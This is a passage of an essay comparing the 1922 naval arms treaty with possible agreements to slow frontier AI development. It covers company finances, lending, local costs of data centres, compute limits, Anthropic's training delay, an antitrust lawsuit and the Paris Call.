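The cost of an agreement also depends on what it stops. If developers stopped training more powerful models but kept selling existing ones, each would save the cost of training and keep much of its income. Part of what a company expects to earn from its next model would also come from its rivals' customers, and if nobody released a new model, no company would lose customers that way. This competition resembles a naval race, in which each side spends heavily to keep its place.

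A joint halt would give up the rest of the expected income, which is new business that better AI would create. The growth of AWS and Azure suggests that the market is expanding quickly, but it does not show how much of that growth depends on models that do not exist yet. Chip makers, data-centre builders and their lenders would lose heavily under almost any halt, even if the developers did not.

### Navies had their investors too

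Private firms also made money from battleships, and the work that new ships would bring to the yards was an argument for building them. Supporters of a large fleet, including Harding, said the nation's commerce needed a navy. If they were right, battleships brought a return, but it went to merchants and shipowners, and little of it appeared in the treasury's accounts.

This makes the contrast with AI less sharp, but two important differences remain. First, how well a battleship protected trade depended on the strength of other navies, so if all three powers cut their fleets in proportion, British merchant ships were about as safe as before. Much of the income from AI does not depend on rivals in this way. A company that saves labour by using an AI model benefits whether or not its competitors have the same model, and it would lose any further benefit if development stopped everywhere.

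The other difference is who makes the decision. Shipbuilders could lobby for orders, but ministers and legislators controlled the money, and the voters who elected them paid the taxes. At an AI company, the people who approve the spending usually expect to share in the profits. Congress also had to vote money for the American fleet every year, while shareholders have no yearly vote on a data centre, and some have little say in any company decision. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which Xinhua reports would help it pay for future investment and leave its existing voting structure in place. Unhappy shareholders can sell, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive to raise money, but this is much weaker than the power to refuse an appropriation.

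### Whether lenders could stop the building

Lenders to AI companies may have more influence than shareholders. Brill argues that the pace of construction now depends partly on whether the companies can keep borrowing in debt markets. He expects the largest companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to be positive again by 2029. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies in his tally could spend $1 trillion in 2027. If both forecasts are about right, the companies would need outside money for roughly a fifth of their investment.

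Lenders have already become more careful. According to Brill, they want faster repayment, better protection in leases, and finished buildings rather than construction sites. *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (赵 2026) reports that 87 per cent of respondents to a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months, up from 50 per cent in May. Yet financially strong American companies could still borrow at interest rates less than one percentage point above the government's.

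Brill finds reassurance in the companies' earnings. Since the end of 2024 their debts have risen by $365 billion, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. But these companies have to replace their servers every six years, so depreciation is among their largest costs, and leaving it out makes them look more profitable than they are.

If investors lost confidence, most of the industry would have to slow down at about the same time, even without an agreement. The slump of 1920–21 similarly put all three naval powers under pressure. But a loss of confidence would hurt some AI companies much more than others. Microsoft had issued no bonds in 2026 and made a profit of $36.6 billion in a single quarter. Smaller cloud companies that borrow against the value of their chips would be in trouble much sooner, and the largest companies could buy the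 smaller ones' equipment cheaply.

If a slump left fewer AI companies, they might find it easier to agree on limits, as three naval powers could agree more easily than ten. But each survivor would also have more computing power, and chips bought before the slump would keep working. A financial crisis might therefore reduce the number of AI developers without slowing the strongest ones much. The naval record gives little reason to expect more restraint than that, since the much deeper depression of the 1930s did not keep Japan within the treaty limits.

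Long contracts also make it expensive to stop. Britain could cancel its four battle cruisers cheaply because it had barely started paying for them. Alphabet, by contrast, had promised $924 billion in future purchases at the end of September, including equipment and energy, and another $152 billion, mostly for leases that had not begun. Together these are more than five times its capital spending for 2026. Alphabet may be able to cancel some contracts, and part of the money would pay for ordinary business, but a halt agreed tomorrow would still leave it with very large bills.

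EconoTimes reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data-centre developers and other businesses involved in AI finance, so a government that wanted to limit AI would also have to consider the effect on them. By contrast, when Britain cancelled its four battle cruisers and cut its navy in 1922, the losses fell mainly on shipyards and dockyard towns. Heavy borrowing can therefore make restraint harder, because more people need the spending to continue.

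### Costs that fall on the public

People outside the AI companies bear part of the burden of AI. The local power company may have to build new lines and generating plants to supply a large data centre. Unless regulators make the data centre pay for these, the power company will recover some of the money from households, whether or not they use AI. People who live nearby may also object to the noise, the demand for water or the loss of land.

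This could create opposition similar to what the naval powers faced, because households that pay more for electricity are in much the same position as taxpayers who had to help pay for battleships. Local politicians have reason to listen to them. Councils can refuse permission for a data centre site, and state regulators can set prices that make data centres less attractive.

These powers are mostly local, however, so a developer who cannot build in one county can try another, and the total amount of computing may hardly change. Companies can also overcome much of the opposition by paying for their own power supply, which would raise their costs but not stop them from building. A naval appropriation, by contrast, covered the whole American fleet, so opponents who defeated it in Congress could stop every ship at once.

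### Limiting chips and limiting AI

An agreement might try to limit the most expensive and visible part of AI development, the chips and the buildings that hold them. The Five-Power Treaty did this for navies, and admirals turned to cruisers. AI developers could similarly put more effort into better software and training data, or into smaller models.

The difficulty may be greater with AI because a given amount of money buys more computing work each year. Suppose Meta does make Muse ten times cheaper to run within a year. If an agreement froze its spending at today's level, Meta could then do ten times as much work, so the limit would have to fall by 90 per cent to keep the amount of work constant. Meta has reason to give investors an optimistic forecast, but even a threefold improvement would require a cut of two-thirds.

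Negotiators could limit the number of chips, or the total computing used to train a model, instead of the money spent. That would account for falling chip prices, but not for software that gets better results from the same amount of computing. Shipbuilders improved their designs too, but a 35,000-ton battleship built in 1936 was recognisably the same kind of weapon as one built in 1922, so the limits could stay the same for as long as the treaty lasted. An agreement on AI would probably need regular revision, and each revision would reopen the argument over how much each party should have.

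### Restraint for reasons other than cost

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main stage of training its next model for at least six weeks, until January. He said it would use the time to improve security and alignment (ensuring that a model does what its developers intend). No particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable systems, until it had better filters against misuse.

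The announcement is good evidence that a company with something to sell can hold back for reasons other than a lack of money. It is weaker evidence that one company's restraint changes much. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors had not promised to wait.

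Britain also stopped first after the war, hoping the Americans would follow, but it saved money by stopping. Anthropic's delay may save very little, since the company still plans to train the model, and it could lose sales if customers switch to a competitor's newer model. Other companies might still delay too if they share Anthropic's worries, or if governments and customers begin to expect it.

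A joint delay would keep companies from losing customers, but it raises a legal problem that navies did not have. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. They claim that the companies' leaders formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

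The subscribers may well lose their suit, since several people can publicly call for the same policy without having agreed to carry it out. But competing companies that do agree to hold back better products may be able to keep their prices up and avoid the cost of developing replacements, at their customers' expense. Competition law is meant to prevent this, and a court may not care that the companies were worried about safety. A joint halt would look more like an ordinary cartel the more money it saved the companies.

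The 1922 agreement was between governments, which did not need anyone's permission to build fewer battleships and had no customers waiting for the ships. Governments could solve the legal problem for AI in the same way, by setting the limits themselves. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition-law experts surveyed opposed an exemption that would leave the matter to the companies, though they welcomed clearer guidance on what companies may discuss.

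The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a first attempt at a joint statement by governments and companies. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

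The Paris Call could still be useful, because governments that learn promptly about accidents may later find it easier to agree on rules. But a signatory could keep every promise in it and still build as many data centres as before, so as a limit on development it is closer to the pre-war Hague peace conferences than to Hughes's list of ships to be scrapped.

The countries and companies with the most to give up were also largely missing. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta together account for almost half of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026. Microsoft signed two weeks after cutting its planned spending for the year by $5 billion. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to suppliers delivering data-centre capacity late.
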